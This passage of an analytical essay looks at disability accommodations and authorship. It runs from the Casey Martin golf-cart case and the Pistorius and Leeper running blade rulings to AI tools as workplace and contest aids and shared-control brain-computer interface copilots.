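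He also objected to how the majority assessed fairness. He argued that sport holds everyone to the same rules to measure abilities that people have in unequal amounts, and that the Act gives a disabled athlete equal access to a competition but not an equal chance of winning it. If judges excuse a player from a rule because it is especially hard on him, Scalia warned, the parents of a Little League baseball player with attention deficit disorder could ask for their son to get a fourth strike. He took no position on whether the Tour was right to refuse Martin a cart, which he called a close question for the Tour to answer.

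Stevens agreed that the Act does not promise an equal chance of winning. He also argued that luck, such as a change in the weather, could affect a tournament more than the fatigue of walking. Scalia reasonably replied that luck falls on players at random, whereas the cart would help Martin every time he played. But Scalia was comparing Martin in a cart with Martin on foot, while Stevens was comparing Martin in a cart with able-bodied players who walked. Choosing between such comparisons became the main difficulty in the running blade cases.

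The majority relied mostly on the statute to answer the claim that all rules are arbitrary. Congress exempted private clubs and religious organisations from this part of the Act, but not sports. It also excused businesses only from changes that would "fundamentally" alter what they offer, and that word would be largely unnecessary if an organiser could make any rule essential just by saying so. This is a strong argument about what Congress enacted, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell an essential rule from a peripheral one.

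The philosopher Bernard Suits gives a better answer in *The Elements of Sport* (1973), using an account of games that he developed in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978). On his account, players pursue a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and the players accept these rules only because doing so makes the game possible. *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, by Mitchell, recounts that golf was one of Suits's own examples, since dropping the ball into the hole by hand would be easier. Suits's shorter definition is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

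Suits therefore agreed with Scalia that a game's obstacles are unnecessary by ordinary standards, but he did not think this made them pointless. He argued that people play games to use capacities that ordinary life gives them little or no chance to use. A good golf swing, for instance, is useless for anything but golf. So a game has an object more specific than amusement, and we can ask how much a given rule contributes to it. Golfers' swings would no longer matter if they could carry the ball to the hole, but golfers who ride between shots still have to make the same swings, perhaps with slightly less tired legs. The exact width of the hole is arbitrary, but the hole has to be narrow enough to make putting difficult.

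The philosopher Thomas Hurka makes a similar distinction in *On Judged Sports* (2015). A golfer may enjoy the exercise of walking the course, but he could get the same exercise from hiking, so the exercise is separate from what makes golf a game. This helps explain why walking seems peripheral to golf. An organiser could still make it part of the contest, as in race walking, where officials disqualify competitors for running.

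Suits's account also gives Scalia some support. Suits held that someone who breaks one of the rules that make up a game is not playing it, and his definition does not rank those rules by importance. The Tour could say that it had invented a slightly harder version of golf in which players must walk. Nothing in Suits's account rules this out, so it remains open who decides what a contest tests. The majority in effect answered that question by looking at how the Tour behaved. That was sensible, because an organiser who keeps making exceptions to a rule probably doesn't regard it as essential. But a tour that had always enforced the rule and had said in writing that it was testing endurance would have had a stronger case. Scalia predicted that sports bodies would realise this and stop granting exceptions voluntarily.

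The justices' lack of expertise is also a problem. *The Dilemma of Ignorance*, a law article about the case, criticises the Court for making confident judgements about golf with little information. Justice Stevens, for example, imagined widening the hole from three inches to six, but a golf hole is four and a quarter inches across. The error made no difference to the result, but it suggests that judges should rely heavily on evidence about what a contest is for.

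### Whether need affects whose act it is

Nobody in the case doubted that Martin hit his own shots, because the cart only carried him to the ball. His leg was irrelevant to this, since the same was true of players over 50 who rode for comfort. If a healthy player had broken the rule and secretly used a cart, the Tour could have punished him, but he would still have hit his own shots.

Needing an aid does not make its output one's own either, although on this view need can explain why we should permit the aid. Suppose a stroke has left a retired politician unable to compose a paragraph, and he hires a ghostwriter for his memoirs. Without her there would be no book. His need may be a good reason for his publisher to accept the arrangement, but he still hasn't written the book. If the ghostwriter did the same work for a celebrity who was merely busy, the celebrity wouldn't have written her book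 either.

Some acts, however, such as winning a tournament, exist only because of rules. If Suits is right, the healthy player who sneaked a ride was not playing the Tour's game, so he couldn't win it even with the lowest score. Martin could win, since the law required the Tour to waive the walking rule for him, partly because he needed the cart. So his need helped him count as having competed, but only by getting him permission to ride. If the Tour had let everyone ride, he would have counted as competing without having to show any need.

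Need can also be evidence of what an aid did. Shock and Silverman (2026), in *Working with the Machine*, a report for the American Foundation for the Blind, describe a blind person who took an online English-speaking test to get a contract. The test warned against having other applications open, so the candidate closed the screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud) and hired a friend to click the buttons. The candidate's blindness is a good explanation for the friend's role, and clicking buttons has nothing to do with speaking English. If a sighted candidate had hired someone to sit beside her, we would suspect the helper of supplying answers. The appeals court reasoned similarly about Martin when it said that the cart only gave him access to the competition.

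This is the best argument for thinking that need matters to attribution. It shows that an aid can replace a function the person lacks while leaving the tested skill or choice to her. But the argument works only if the aid does nothing beyond replacing the missing function, and if that function isn't the one being tested. The first condition is hard to establish when, for example, a robotic arm combines its user's signals with its own calculations. The second fails for the politician who could no longer compose a paragraph, because composing was the function being tested. If both conditions hold, the performance is the person's own whether or not she needed the aid. So need is useful evidence mainly when we don't know what the aid did.

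We can test this on two insurance claims assessors who use the same AI system: Ruth, who is blind, and Daniel, who is sighted. Each receives photographs of a flooded kitchen, has the system describe them, and decides how much the company should pay. The description mentions swollen cupboard doors and a water mark ten centimetres up the wall. Each concludes from experience that the floor will have to come up, and approves £3,000. Ruth needed the description and Daniel was only saving time, but both made the decision themselves. Now suppose the system adds that the damage looks like the result of a slow leak and recommends rejecting the claim, and each assessor pastes this into a report without thinking about it. Neither has assessed the claim, and Ruth's blindness doesn't make the system's assessment hers.

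Ruth's need may even put her in a weaker position than Daniel. He can look at the photograph and notice that the description left out some black mould, but she has to trust the description, much as the absent man in *Kime v. Brooks* had to trust the person who signed for him. Her decision is still her own, but an error in the description is more likely to mislead her, so her employer has a reason to give her another way to check it.

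The answer would change if the two were taking an exam in judging damage from photographs, because the system would then be doing part of the tested work for both of them. Ruth could reasonably argue that the exam was unfair to blind candidates and should change, but that would not mean she had shown the skill it tested.

### AI as an accommodation at work

Many workplaces probably have employees like Ruth and Daniel. Shock and Silverman analysed survey answers from 1,374 workers, collected between July and October 2025. They found that 68% used AI at work, with no difference between disabled and non-disabled people. Among disabled workers, 32% used it to describe images and 25% to caption speech, compared with 13% and 14% of non-disabled workers. The sample was unusually well educated, so these figures may not hold for the whole workforce. Still, they suggest that using an AI tool doesn't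 show that someone needs it, even when the tool's main purpose is to help disabled people.

Employees come under a different part of the Americans with Disabilities Act from the one Martin used. An employer must make reasonable accommodations that let a qualified person perform the "essential functions" of the job, an idea similar to the essential skill in a contest. The law firm Maynard Nexsen's note *Use of AI Tools as a Reasonable Accommodation?* (2026) advises employers to ask whether an AI tool would let the employee perform these functions without removing or materially altering them. It also advises them to consider the tool's cost and its risks to privacy and security, and to look for an effective alternative if the request would cause undue hardship.

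Employers have had little official guidance on AI tools as accommodations. Maynard Nexsen describes a case against Disney as the first lawsuit over one. According to HCAMag's *Disney faces lawsuit over worker's prescription smart glasses accommodation*, Angeliz Bruno Cedeno, a security host at Disney World in Florida, sued in October 2025, alleging discrimination and retaliation. Her doctor had prescribed Meta smart glasses for light sensitivity and astigmatism, and Disney banned smart glasses for all employees. The case was still at an early stage in March 2026.

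Smart glasses have a camera and an AI assistant as well as lenses. If Cedeno needs only the lenses, ordinary tinted glasses might be enough, and Disney could object to the camera without refusing her anything she needs. If she also needs the assistant, the dispute is harder to resolve. Most general-purpose AI raises the same problem, because a chatbot that supplies a function someone lacks can usually do much of the rest of the task too, whereas a golf cart does little for a golfer except carry him around.

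Another candidate in Shock and Silverman's survey, who was blind, had to take a hiring test that asked for decisions based on images. The candidate used ChatGPT to find out what the images showed, but its answers kept changing, and the candidate thought this might be why they didn't get the job. They needed only descriptions, but they could also have asked ChatGPT for the decisions. An employer who knew only that the candidate had used ChatGPT could not have known whether it had described the images or made the decisions.

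With writing, it can be hard even in principle to separate the function a person needs help with from the work itself. Seramount's *AI as a Reasonable Adjustment for Neurodivergent Employees* (2026) proposes generative AI to support staff (usually those with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia) with written communication, memory, concentration and information processing. An employer could give a dyslexic employee a tool that only corrects spelling. But an employee with ADHD may need help putting her points in order, and in a report that argues for something, the order is part of the argument. The functions the paper lists are also much closer to the essential functions of an office job than walking is to the essence of golf.

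Neither reading of "necessary" works well for chatbots. On the strict reading, hardly anyone needs one, because a narrower program or a human assistant could usually supply the missing function. But that would be a poor reason to refuse a chatbot to someone it helps, just as the availability of scooters was a poor reason to refuse Baughman her Segway. On Kozinski's reading, which concerned visitors rather than employees, the test is whether the aid makes the experience less onerous and more like other people's. A chatbot could do that for many disabled workers, but it could also do much of their work for them. It therefore seems better to assess need one function at a time, and to consider separately what else the program did.

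For many employees, the immediate obstacles are more practical. One worker in the survey, who was blind and had ADHD, was allowed to use AI meeting transcripts and summaries but couldn't get them if the host lacked the right administrator access. Others could not use image-description tools on documents containing personal information. Shock and Silverman recommend that employers consider these uses when writing their AI policies.

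Some employers may avoid the question of need by giving the same tools to everyone. According to HR Dive (2026), a speaker at a 2026 conference on disability management said that many accessibility features, including closed captions, began as an accommodation for someone at a technology firm. When everyone has such a tool, nobody has to disclose a disability to get it. But a colleague who sees someone using it cannot tell from that which part of the work the person could not have done without it.

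## Advantage and the running blade cases

The choice of comparison had divided Stevens and Scalia over Casey Martin's cart, and it mattered even more in two disputes over Oscar Pistorius and Blake Leeper, sprinters without lower legs. Both men ran the 400 metres on curved carbon-fibre blades and wanted to race at the Olympics against runners with natural legs. Arbitrators had to decide whether the blades only made up for the missing legs or made the men faster than they would have been with natural legs.

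### Pistorius and net advantage

In 2007 the IAAF, athletics' world governing body (now World Athletics), banned technical devices that gave the user "an advantage over another athlete not using such a device". It then had scientists in Cologne test the South African sprinter Pistorius. They studied the mechanics of his sprinting and measured his oxygen intake and blood lactate (a by-product of hard exercise) during a simulated 400 metres. The IAAF concluded that his blades lost far less energy than a human ankle and gave him a mechanical advantage of more than 30%. In January 2008 it ruled him ineligible.

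Pistorius appealed, and a second team of scientists tested him in Houston. They measured how much oxygen he used and how long he could hold a given speed before tiring. On both measures he resembled able-bodied runners.

The arbitrators ruled for Pistorius in *Pistorius v. IAAF* (2008). The IAAF had argued that an advantage in any part of the race broke the rule, whatever disadvantages came with it. The arbitrators replied that a runner whose device hinders him more than it helps him is at a disadvantage, so the IAAF, which accepted the burden of proof, had to show an "overall net advantage". The Cologne tests could not show this because, at the IAAF's request, the scientists had studied his mechanics only when he was already running at speed in a straight line, which left out the start, where he was slow. Pistorius ran at the London Olympics in 2012.

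The decision protected what the arbitrators called a "passive device". A passive blade bends when the runner lands and springs back as he pushes off, but it can't return more energy than he put in. A motorised blade would add energy of its own, so this reasoning doesn't cover it. It is reasonable to be more suspicious of powered devices, but whether a device is powered doesn't determine whether it gives an advantage. A bicycle is passive, yet it would give its rider an unfair advantage in the 400 metres, and a powered ankle might push off more weakly than the calf muscle it replaced.

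The scientists who had helped Pistorius soon disagreed about what their own data showed. In 2009 two of them, Peter Weyand and Matthew Bundle, argued that his light blades gave him a clear advantage. He could swing his legs forward 17% faster than the average for six holders of the 100-metre record. Their colleagues Alena Grabowski and Hugh Herr thought the data were inconclusive and that he might even be at a disadvantage. According to the IAAF, the arbitrators had never seen these measurements. All four scientists later gave evidence in Leeper's case, two on each side.

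### Who has to prove it

When the evidence about an aid is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. In 2015 the IAAF moved that burden to the athlete. That year Markus Rehm, a German long jumper with one blade, jumped far enough to have won either of the two previous Olympic titles. He commissioned a study, but its scientists couldn't say whether his blade helped him overall. That result kept him out under the new rule, though it would have let him compete under the old one.

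Leeper, an American, was born without most of his calf muscles, shin bones and feet. In 2018 he ran the 400 metres in 44.42 seconds, fast enough to qualify for the next Olympics. The IAAF refused to recognise his times because he had not shown that his blades gave him no advantage. He asked which tests he should take and waited eight months for an answer.

In 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport held that the IAAF's rule unlawfully placed the burden of proof on the athlete. The rule applied to everyone, but able-bodied runners hardly ever need a mechanical aid, so in practice it fell on disabled athletes. Because this made the rule indirectly discriminatory, the IAAF had to show that it was necessary, reasonable and proportionate. The arbitrators accepted that the IAAF could exclude aids that do more than compensate for a disability, but not that an athlete should have to prove that his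 aid doesn't.

Their main reason was the practical difficulty of proving a negative. Leeper had to show that his blades gave him no advantage, using expensive science that most disabled athletes could not pay for. His own experts and lawyers worked for free. Scientists advising the IAAF suggested that he should have recruited Olympic-level runners, fitted them with devices that mimicked his blades, given them time to train, and timed them with and without the devices. The IAAF had a clear procedure for checking new running shoes but none for blades. Under a neighbouring rule about other technology, the IAAF itself had to prove that a device gave an advantage.

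The IAAF argued that the athlete controls the evidence. The arbitrators answered that the IAAF could get race results without him, and that if he unreasonably refused to be tested, they could count that against him. So they deleted the words that put the burden of proof on the athlete and left the rest of the rule in force. The IAAF now had to prove that Leeper's blades gave him an overall advantage, and he would get the benefit of any serious doubt.

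### Which runner to compare

The rule referred to an advantage over "an athlete not using such aid", without identifying this athlete. We can write the test as a comparison of two times:

*advantage = baseline time − time with the aid*

A positive result means the aid makes the runner faster than the baseline. Leeper ran his best time, 44.38 seconds, in 2019, so the result for him depends on the baseline time.

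| Baseline | Baseline time | Leeper's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest 400-metre runner in history (as of 2020) | 43.03 s | −1.35 s |
| A runner who only just qualifies for the Olympics | 44.90 s | +0.52 s |
| Leeper with natural legs, by his own expert's estimate | 42.57 s | −1.81 s |
| Leeper with natural legs, by the IAAF's more cautious estimate | about 50.6 s | about +6.2 s |
| Leeper with neither natural legs nor blades | none, since he could not race | unlimited |

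Leeper's lawyer wanted to compare him with other elite runners, but couldn't explain which ones. The arbitrators thought it absurd to compare him with the fastest runner in the world, because any athlete could then use any aid that left him slightly slower than the record holder. They saw no principled way to choose a slower runner. Comparing Leeper with himself on his stumps would be equally absurd, because it would disqualify every amputee whose blades worked at all.

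The remaining baseline was Leeper himself, as he would have been if born with intact legs. The IAAF had argued for this baseline but admitted that it didn't fit the wording of its rule well. Oddly, the arbitrators adopted the IAAF's reading even though they had said they would read any ambiguity against the IAAF, which wrote the rule. They thought no other reading was workable, and Grabowski, Leeper's main expert, had tried to make the same comparison in her study.

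This baseline is attractive because it separates making up for a disability from going beyond that. Its weakness is that it relies on a hypothetical version of Leeper. If he had been born with natural legs, he might have run differently, trained differently or chosen basketball instead. The arbitrators acknowledged that the time he would have run could only be a matter of "informed estimation".

### A faster man than the record holder

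Grabowski estimated that the blades cost Leeper 1.41 seconds at the start, because he has no calf muscles to push with, and 0.40 seconds on the bends, because a blade twists when the runner leans. She found no advantage elsewhere, so she added the two figures together and concluded that he would run 1.81 seconds faster on natural legs:

*44.38 − 1.81 = 42.57 seconds*

This would have beaten the world record by almost half a second. If he also saved the 1.41 seconds in a 100-metre race, his best time there would fall from 10.91 to 9.50 seconds, which would also be a world record. The arbitrators did not think it likely that Leeper would have been the fastest sprinter in history without his disability, and concluded that Grabowski had left something out.

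The 1.41-second figure also had problems. Grabowski timed Leeper's acceleration over 20 metres and used a formula to predict that he could run 100 metres in 12.45 seconds. But Leeper had run the first 100 metres of a 400-metre race in 11.92 seconds, when he was presumably saving some energy. Grabowski replied that athletes usually race faster than laboratory tests predict. That is a fair point, but the method's predicted time was 1.54 seconds too slow for Leeper and only 0.75 seconds too slow for the average able-bodied runner.

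The world records are a good reason to reject the figure of 1.81 seconds, but they don't show that Leeper had an advantage. If the blades slowed him by half a second overall, he would run 43.88 seconds on natural legs, which would be an outstanding time but not a record. To win, the IAAF needed evidence that the blades gave him an advantage that outweighed his slow start.

### Height

The IAAF found that evidence in the length of the blades. Leeper stood 189.2 centimetres tall on them. Paralympic sport uses a formula called MASH (maximum allowable standing height) to estimate how tall a double amputee could have been with natural legs. It is a weighted sum of the athlete's sitting height and the lengths of his thigh, upper arm and forearm, plus 1.91 centimetres for normal variation. For Leeper it gave 174.4 centimetres, so he was running almost 15 centimetres above that limit.

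Weyand and Bundle, now working for the IAAF, explained why this would make him faster. While a runner's foot is on the ground, his body travels forward by roughly the length of his leg. If each contact with the ground takes the same time, a longer leg carries him further in that time. Shortening Leeper's legs by 14%, from 107 to 92 centimetres, should reduce his top speed by about the same proportion, from 11.4 to 9.8 metres per second. If his whole race slowed equally, it would take 51.6 seconds. The two scientists estimated a somewhat larger loss of about eight seconds.

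Grabowski and Herr replied that runners on longer blades take fewer steps, which cancels the gain. They relied on a study of five double amputees that found no significant link between blade height and top speed. The arbitrators gave several good reasons for not relying on it. Five people are too few to rule out an effect, and the runners had little time to get used to the changes. When the runners used their normal model at its normal stiffness, four of the five ran fastest on blades that were two or four centimetres taller.

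The arbitrators also endorsed the common-sense argument that if length made no difference, Leeper would run equally fast on the shortest usable blades and on blades so tall that he wobbled. This argument is much less persuasive, because even if some lengths are worse than others, the best length could still be close to his natural one.

Comparisons with other amputees are more helpful. The award says in one passage that 29 double amputees had run 400 metres in under 50 seconds, and in another that nine of 29 had. But it consistently places six of them among roughly the fastest 3% of serious 400-metre runners, a surprising number for such a rare disability. The seven fastest amputees over the distance had all lost both legs, although losing one is far more common. Someone with one natural leg has to match his blade to it, so he can't make himself taller. This pattern fits the height explanation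 well, but it could also have other causes, such as the awkwardness of running on two unlike legs.

Herr objected that nobody measures able-bodied runners, some of whom are taller than Leeper. The arbitrators answered that an able-bodied runner can't choose the length of his shins. They accepted that running several inches too tall made Leeper several seconds faster than he would be on natural legs, even after allowing for the start and the bends. They ruled that he could not use these blades at the Olympics or World Athletics championships.

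### The second application

Leeper tried again with blades that made him 185.42 centimetres tall. In April 2021, World Athletics (2021) announced that a review panel had turned him down, though this time the governing body had the burden of proof. Two months later, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2021) dismissed his second appeal because he was still 11 centimetres above his height limit. By then he had also lost his challenge to the first award in the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, which ruled on 2 June, according to Sportlegis' *Applicability of the prohibition of discrimination as part of public policy* (2022).

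The second appeal was mainly about the formula. It came from measurements of white athletes, and other researchers had checked it on small groups in Japan and Australia. Leeper, who is Black, argued that nobody should apply it to him until someone had tested it on Black athletes of African descent. Herr had made the same objection to the first ruling, calling the reliance on such limited studies "inexplicable" in Winston & Strawn's *Court of Arbitration for Sport CAS invalidates World Athletics rule*, a statement by Leeper's law firm.

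The arbitrators accepted scientific evidence that body proportions vary more with geographic distance than with race, and they had limited evidence that the formula worked for Black athletes. They still urged World Athletics to test it on Black athletes, which all the experts thought desirable. This is hard to reconcile with the first ruling, under which Leeper was to get the benefit of any serious doubt. An 11-centimetre gap may be larger than any plausible error in the formula, but the missing data could decide the case of an athlete only two centimetres over the limit.

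After these rulings, the rule allowed a mechanical aid unless World Athletics could show that it gave an overall advantage. Leeper could still use his new blades at other international competitions, but according to World Athletics' *Court of Arbitration decision on second appeal from Blake Leeper* (2021), his results would be "listed separately and not recognised". In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Markus Rehm v. International Olympic Committee (IOC) & World Athletics (WA)* (2021), a case about Rehm's attempt to jump at the Tokyo Olympics, the arbitrator noted that no rule let athletes apply in advance for permission to use an aid.

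### The parallel with banned drugs

Sport already used a similar baseline for medicines. A runner with diabetes needs insulin, a banned substance. She can apply for a therapeutic use exemption, which permits a banned drug for a medical condition. The drug must be "highly unlikely" to improve her performance beyond a return to her normal state of health. The baseline is therefore her own performance in good health, not her rivals' performance or her own without treatment.

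The IAAF called this "exactly analogous" to its rule on blades. It pointed out that if an aid were acceptable whenever its user performed within the range of other elite athletes, a mediocre runner could take steroids until he was as good as the best. This is a strong argument against using other athletes as the baseline.

The parallel is less helpful on the burden of proof. Athletes who want a drug exemption must show that they qualify, and the IAAF thought Leeper should have to do the same. The Court of Arbitration for Sport found this partly persuasive, but pointed out that the drug rules were not written with disabled athletes in mind and do not seem to affect them especially. The baseline is also easier to find in the drug case. Doctors know what healthy blood sugar looks like, and the runner may have raced for years before she became ill. Leeper had never had natural legs, so he had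 no earlier results to consult.

### A baseline for a writer

Writers who use AI because of a disability are usually more like Leeper than like the runner with diabetes. Suppose Gareth, who is dyslexic, enters an essay contest marked out of 100. He would score 55 on his own, 65 if he weren't dyslexic, and 85 with a language model rewriting his draft. The model gives him an advantage of 30 marks over his unaided score, but none over a rival who scores 90. By the standard in Leeper's case, his advantage is 20 marks, because the first 10 only make up for his dyslexia.

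It is hard to know that the middle figure is 65. The arbitrators imagined Leeper as he would have been if born with natural legs. If we imagine Gareth born without dyslexia, he might have read hundreds more books as a child and become a much better writer, or he might have become an engineer and never entered. It seems more sensible to imagine him as he is today, but without the difficulties dyslexia now causes him. The organisers could estimate this by correcting the spelling in his draft before they mark it. But the estimate would probably be too low, because someone who worries about spelling may write "big" when he would rather write "monumental".

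With a strong model, the exact figure hardly matters. A blade depends on the body above it, so a slow runner on Leeper's blades would still be slow. A language model can produce a fluent essay for anyone who types a one-line request. If that essay would get 85 marks whoever asked for it, the model takes every writer whose unimpaired baseline is below 85 past that baseline, and it helps the weakest writers most. As models improve, that mark rises while the writers' baselines stay the same. Only writers who are better than the model would not exceed their baselines, and they have the least reason to let it rewrite their work.

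### Limiting the aid instead of measuring the result

The height limit suggests a way around this problem. Officials limit the feature of the aid most likely to make a runner too fast, instead of estimating how fast he would have been. They can check it before the race, using the same formula for everyone. This also avoids the unfairness of treating an athlete's success as evidence against him. The arbitrators were suspicious of Grabowski's estimate partly because Leeper was already so fast. If a disabled runner really were the most talented sprinter in history, the same reasoning would count against him, whereas a height limit would let him break the record.

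A limit can be too loose or too strict. The formula does not cover a blade's weight, stiffness or shape, although one study found that J-shaped blades like Leeper's raised top speed by 8% compared with C-shaped ones. A limit may also make the athlete slower than he would be on natural legs. If shorter blades slowed Leeper by eight seconds, he would run about 52.4 seconds on legal ones. The IAAF's more cautious estimate implies about 50.6 seconds on natural legs, because he would then also avoid the slow start and the trouble on the bends. But Weyand thought Leeper started slowly because he was too tall, in which case shorter blades would recover some of that time.

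For AI, limiting what the aid can do still seems better than measuring the result. The organisers of Gareth's contest could give him a program that corrects spelling but can't add, remove or reorder sentences. They could test the program beforehand, and they wouldn't need to guess what he would have scored without dyslexia. If he then wrote a brilliant essay, nobody would have to work out whether its quality came from the program.

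But the organisers would have to choose the right feature to limit. Length was a good choice for blades if Weyand was right about what makes a runner fast. Limiting how many words a language model may write would do little good, because one well-chosen sentence can rescue an argument. It would be better to limit what the program may do. To set that limit, the organisers would have to decide what the contest is testing, much as the Supreme Court had to decide whether walking was essential to golf. A spelling corrector, for example, is harmless in an essay contest but ruins a spelling test. It also doesn't help with the slow reading that dyslexia can cause, so Gareth might need extra time as well.

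The ruling on the burden of proof doesn't bind exam boards, but its reasons apply to them at least as well as to the IAAF. If a board told dyslexic candidates to prove that their software gave them no advantage, each would face a smaller version of Leeper's problem, without a laboratory or free lawyers. The board has the marks of thousands of earlier candidates and can test a program once for everybody.

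### Whether an advantage changes whose act it is

Nobody in either case disputed that the athlete himself ran the race. Leeper trained for years and ran 400 metres in 44.38 seconds, whatever the blades contributed. Similarly, if a new shoe made a runner two seconds faster, her rivals might complain that the shoe was unfair, but they would not deny that she had run.

An aid can also take over an act without giving any advantage. Suppose a grandmaster plays whatever a chess engine (a program that calculates moves) suggests, and the engine is weaker than she is. She plays worse than she would have alone. It would still be misleading to call the game an example of her chess, because she moved the pieces but didn't work out the moves. Similarly, someone who covers 400 metres on a mobility scooter at walking pace hasn't run the distance, even though he gains no advantage over the runners.

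So an advantage is neither necessary nor sufficient for an act to stop being someone's own. This is a problem for organisers who try to detect AI use by looking for results that are too good. A sudden improvement can justify an investigation, because an engine is one likely explanation when a weak player starts to play like a champion. But an organiser who relied on results alone would miss the grandmaster and wrongly accuse a player who had spent the winter studying.

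Advantage has more to do with credit. The IAAF wanted to know whether Leeper achieved his times "solely through his natural athletic ability". If the arbitrators were right, the length of his blades made him several seconds faster, so his times exaggerate his talent. A naturally tall runner didn't earn his long legs either, but the arbitrators answered that a governing body may decide that natural talent, training and effort should determine who wins, not artificial aids. This is a reasonable choice about what sport should reward, but people apply different standards to other activities, and readers of a novel may admire the writer's talent without minding that she used a thesaurus.

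The distinction between passive and powered aids may be more useful for attributing an action than for measuring an advantage. As Herr testified, a passive blade has "no computational intelligence, no sensors, and no muscle-like actuators". It can't do anything the runner hasn't set in motion. An ankle with a motor, sensors and a processor could push off harder than he intended, or at a moment he didn't choose. Even if it made him no faster than natural legs would, we could reasonably ask how much of the stride was his.

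## Who authors a movement when a machine shares control

A powered ankle would share control of the stride with its wearer. In shared control, a person's signals and a machine's own calculations together determine a movement or output. Engineers have taken this much further with robotic arms that people steer through a brain-computer interface, which records brain activity and turns it into commands. Someone with severe paralysis may have no other way to steer an arm. Because the commands are unreliable, many of these systems include a "copilot", a program that estimates what the person is trying to do and helps carry it out. When the arm lifts a cup, it may be unclear whether the person or the copilot selected it.

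### From a brain signal to a movement

Some interfaces use electrodes that surgeons implant in the brain. Others use electroencephalography (EEG), which needs no surgery because the electrodes sit on the scalp. But each EEG electrode picks up the combined activity of a great many nerve cells, along with electrical noise from the eyes and muscles. To get commands from these recordings, researchers ask the person to attempt or imagine certain movements repeatedly, and train a program called a decoder to recognise the pattern that goes with each. If the person later attempts to move their left leg, for example, the decoder might produce the command "left".

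Decoders often misidentify the user's choice. In *Robotic Grasping and Placement Controlled by EEG-Based Hybrid Visual and Motor Imagery* (2026), participants used imagination alone to choose an object and a place to put it, and a robot carried out the choice. The decoder identified the object correctly 40.23% of the time and the placement 62.59%. The whole task succeeded in 20.88% of attempts.

A copilot can compensate for some of these errors because people usually move with a goal in mind. Someone steering an arm over a table with a cup and a pill bottle on it probably wants one of them, and not the bare wood in between. The copilot guesses which, works out its own command for getting there, and blends the two commands:

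*final command = (1 − a) × person's command + a × machine's command*

Here *a* is the machine's share of control, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the person's decoded command would move the arm left at 10 centimetres per second, the machine's would move it right at 5, and *a* is 0.4. The arm moves left at (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 5) = 4 centimetres per second.

Designers usually let the machine's share rise as it becomes more confident about the goal, but some set a limit. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) applied the formula to brain-controlled arms and reserved a minimum share for the user. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) capped the machine's share at 0.8 in a joystick-controlled system so that the user could always correct the machine. Even with this cap, all the motion comes from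 the machine if the user lets go of the joystick, because her command is then zero. Belsare and colleagues intended this as a way for her to hand over control, but she might also let go because she is tired or confused.

To guess the goal, many copilots use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

*probability of a goal, given the signals ∝ prior probability of the goal × probability of those signals if it were the goal*

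The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior is the probability the machine assigns to each goal before the person does anything. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) start with an even prior, and each command that points toward an object raises that object's probability. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the machine's best share of control falls as it becomes less certain of the goal and rises as obstacles leave less room for error.

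This is sensible engineering, but a machine can become certain either because the person gave clear signals or because the prior heavily favored one option from the start. The blending formula treats these cases alike, although in the second the machine takes over using a guess based little on what the person has just done.

### The UCLA copilots

The best-known results with EEG come from the University of California, Los Angeles, where Lee and colleagues tested two copilots on four people (*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). Three had no motor impairment, and the fourth, who was paralysed from the waist down, gave commands by attempting to move his legs. To make sure the decoder was reading such attempts and not eye movements, the researchers trained it partly on a task in which the prompt for a movement could appear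 in any of eight places. They also confirmed that its network's output did not reliably indicate where the prompt had been.

The first task was to move a cursor to one of eight targets arranged in a circle and hold it there for half a second. The cursor copilot, a neural network with a memory of recent events, learned by trial and error over 1.2 million steps. In *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, Hart (2025) quotes a co-author who says that a copilot of this kind infers what the user wants from the surroundings, how the task works, the history of control and the decoder's current output. With the cursor copilot's help, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate.

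For the second task, a camera and an image-recognition program located four blocks and four crosses on a table while the participant steered a robotic arm above them. Whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of a block or an available cross, the copilot took over and picked up or put down the block. The paralysed man moved a single block to its target in 10 of 32 attempts with the copilot and in none of 32 without it. The other three participants together succeeded in 63 of 80 attempts with the copilot and 25 of 80 without it. The paralysed man could move all four blocks in a prescribed order only with the copilot, and this took him about six and a half minutes, according to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

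The publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, applied the nearly fourfold gain to the robotic arm as well as the cursor. But the participant with paralysis had never succeeded with the arm without AI assistance, so his improvement with it can't be expressed as a multiple.

The arm copilot did the part that needed precision, but the man seems to have kept most of the choice. The arm would grip any block he brought it close to, so the block it gripped depended on where he steered. With four blocks and four crosses, someone steering at random would get the right block to the right cross about once in sixteen attempts at best, or twice in 32. He did it ten times in 32 attempts.

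In four of his seven attempts at the four-block task, however, the arm gripped a block only if that block also ranked first on a score based on its distance and the direction of his decoded movement. Once, the arm passed over the correct block and picked up a wrong one. Calling that mistake his would be unfair, because he had steered to the right place.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), neuroengineer Eduardo Fernández noted that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks were not designed to resemble daily life. He also thought that the AI helped "without taking control away from the user". That seems right for this patient, but Lee and colleagues also tested two other paraplegic volunteers for a day and stopped because the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well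 enough. If they had continued, a copilot would have had to rely almost entirely on its prior.

### A choice between two blocks

Suppose Nadia, who cannot move her arms, is looking at a red block and a blue one. She tries to signal the one she wants, and the decoder outputs "red" or "blue", correctly 70% of the time. The machine then picks up whichever block it calculates is more probable and makes the whole movement itself, so *a* is 1.

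If the machine starts with an even prior, her signal decides. A "blue" reading makes the odds 7 to 3 in favour of blue, and the machine picks up the blue block. But suppose she has wanted the red block on 99 of the last 100 occasions, and the machine starts with a prior of 99 to 1. After a "blue" reading, the odds are:

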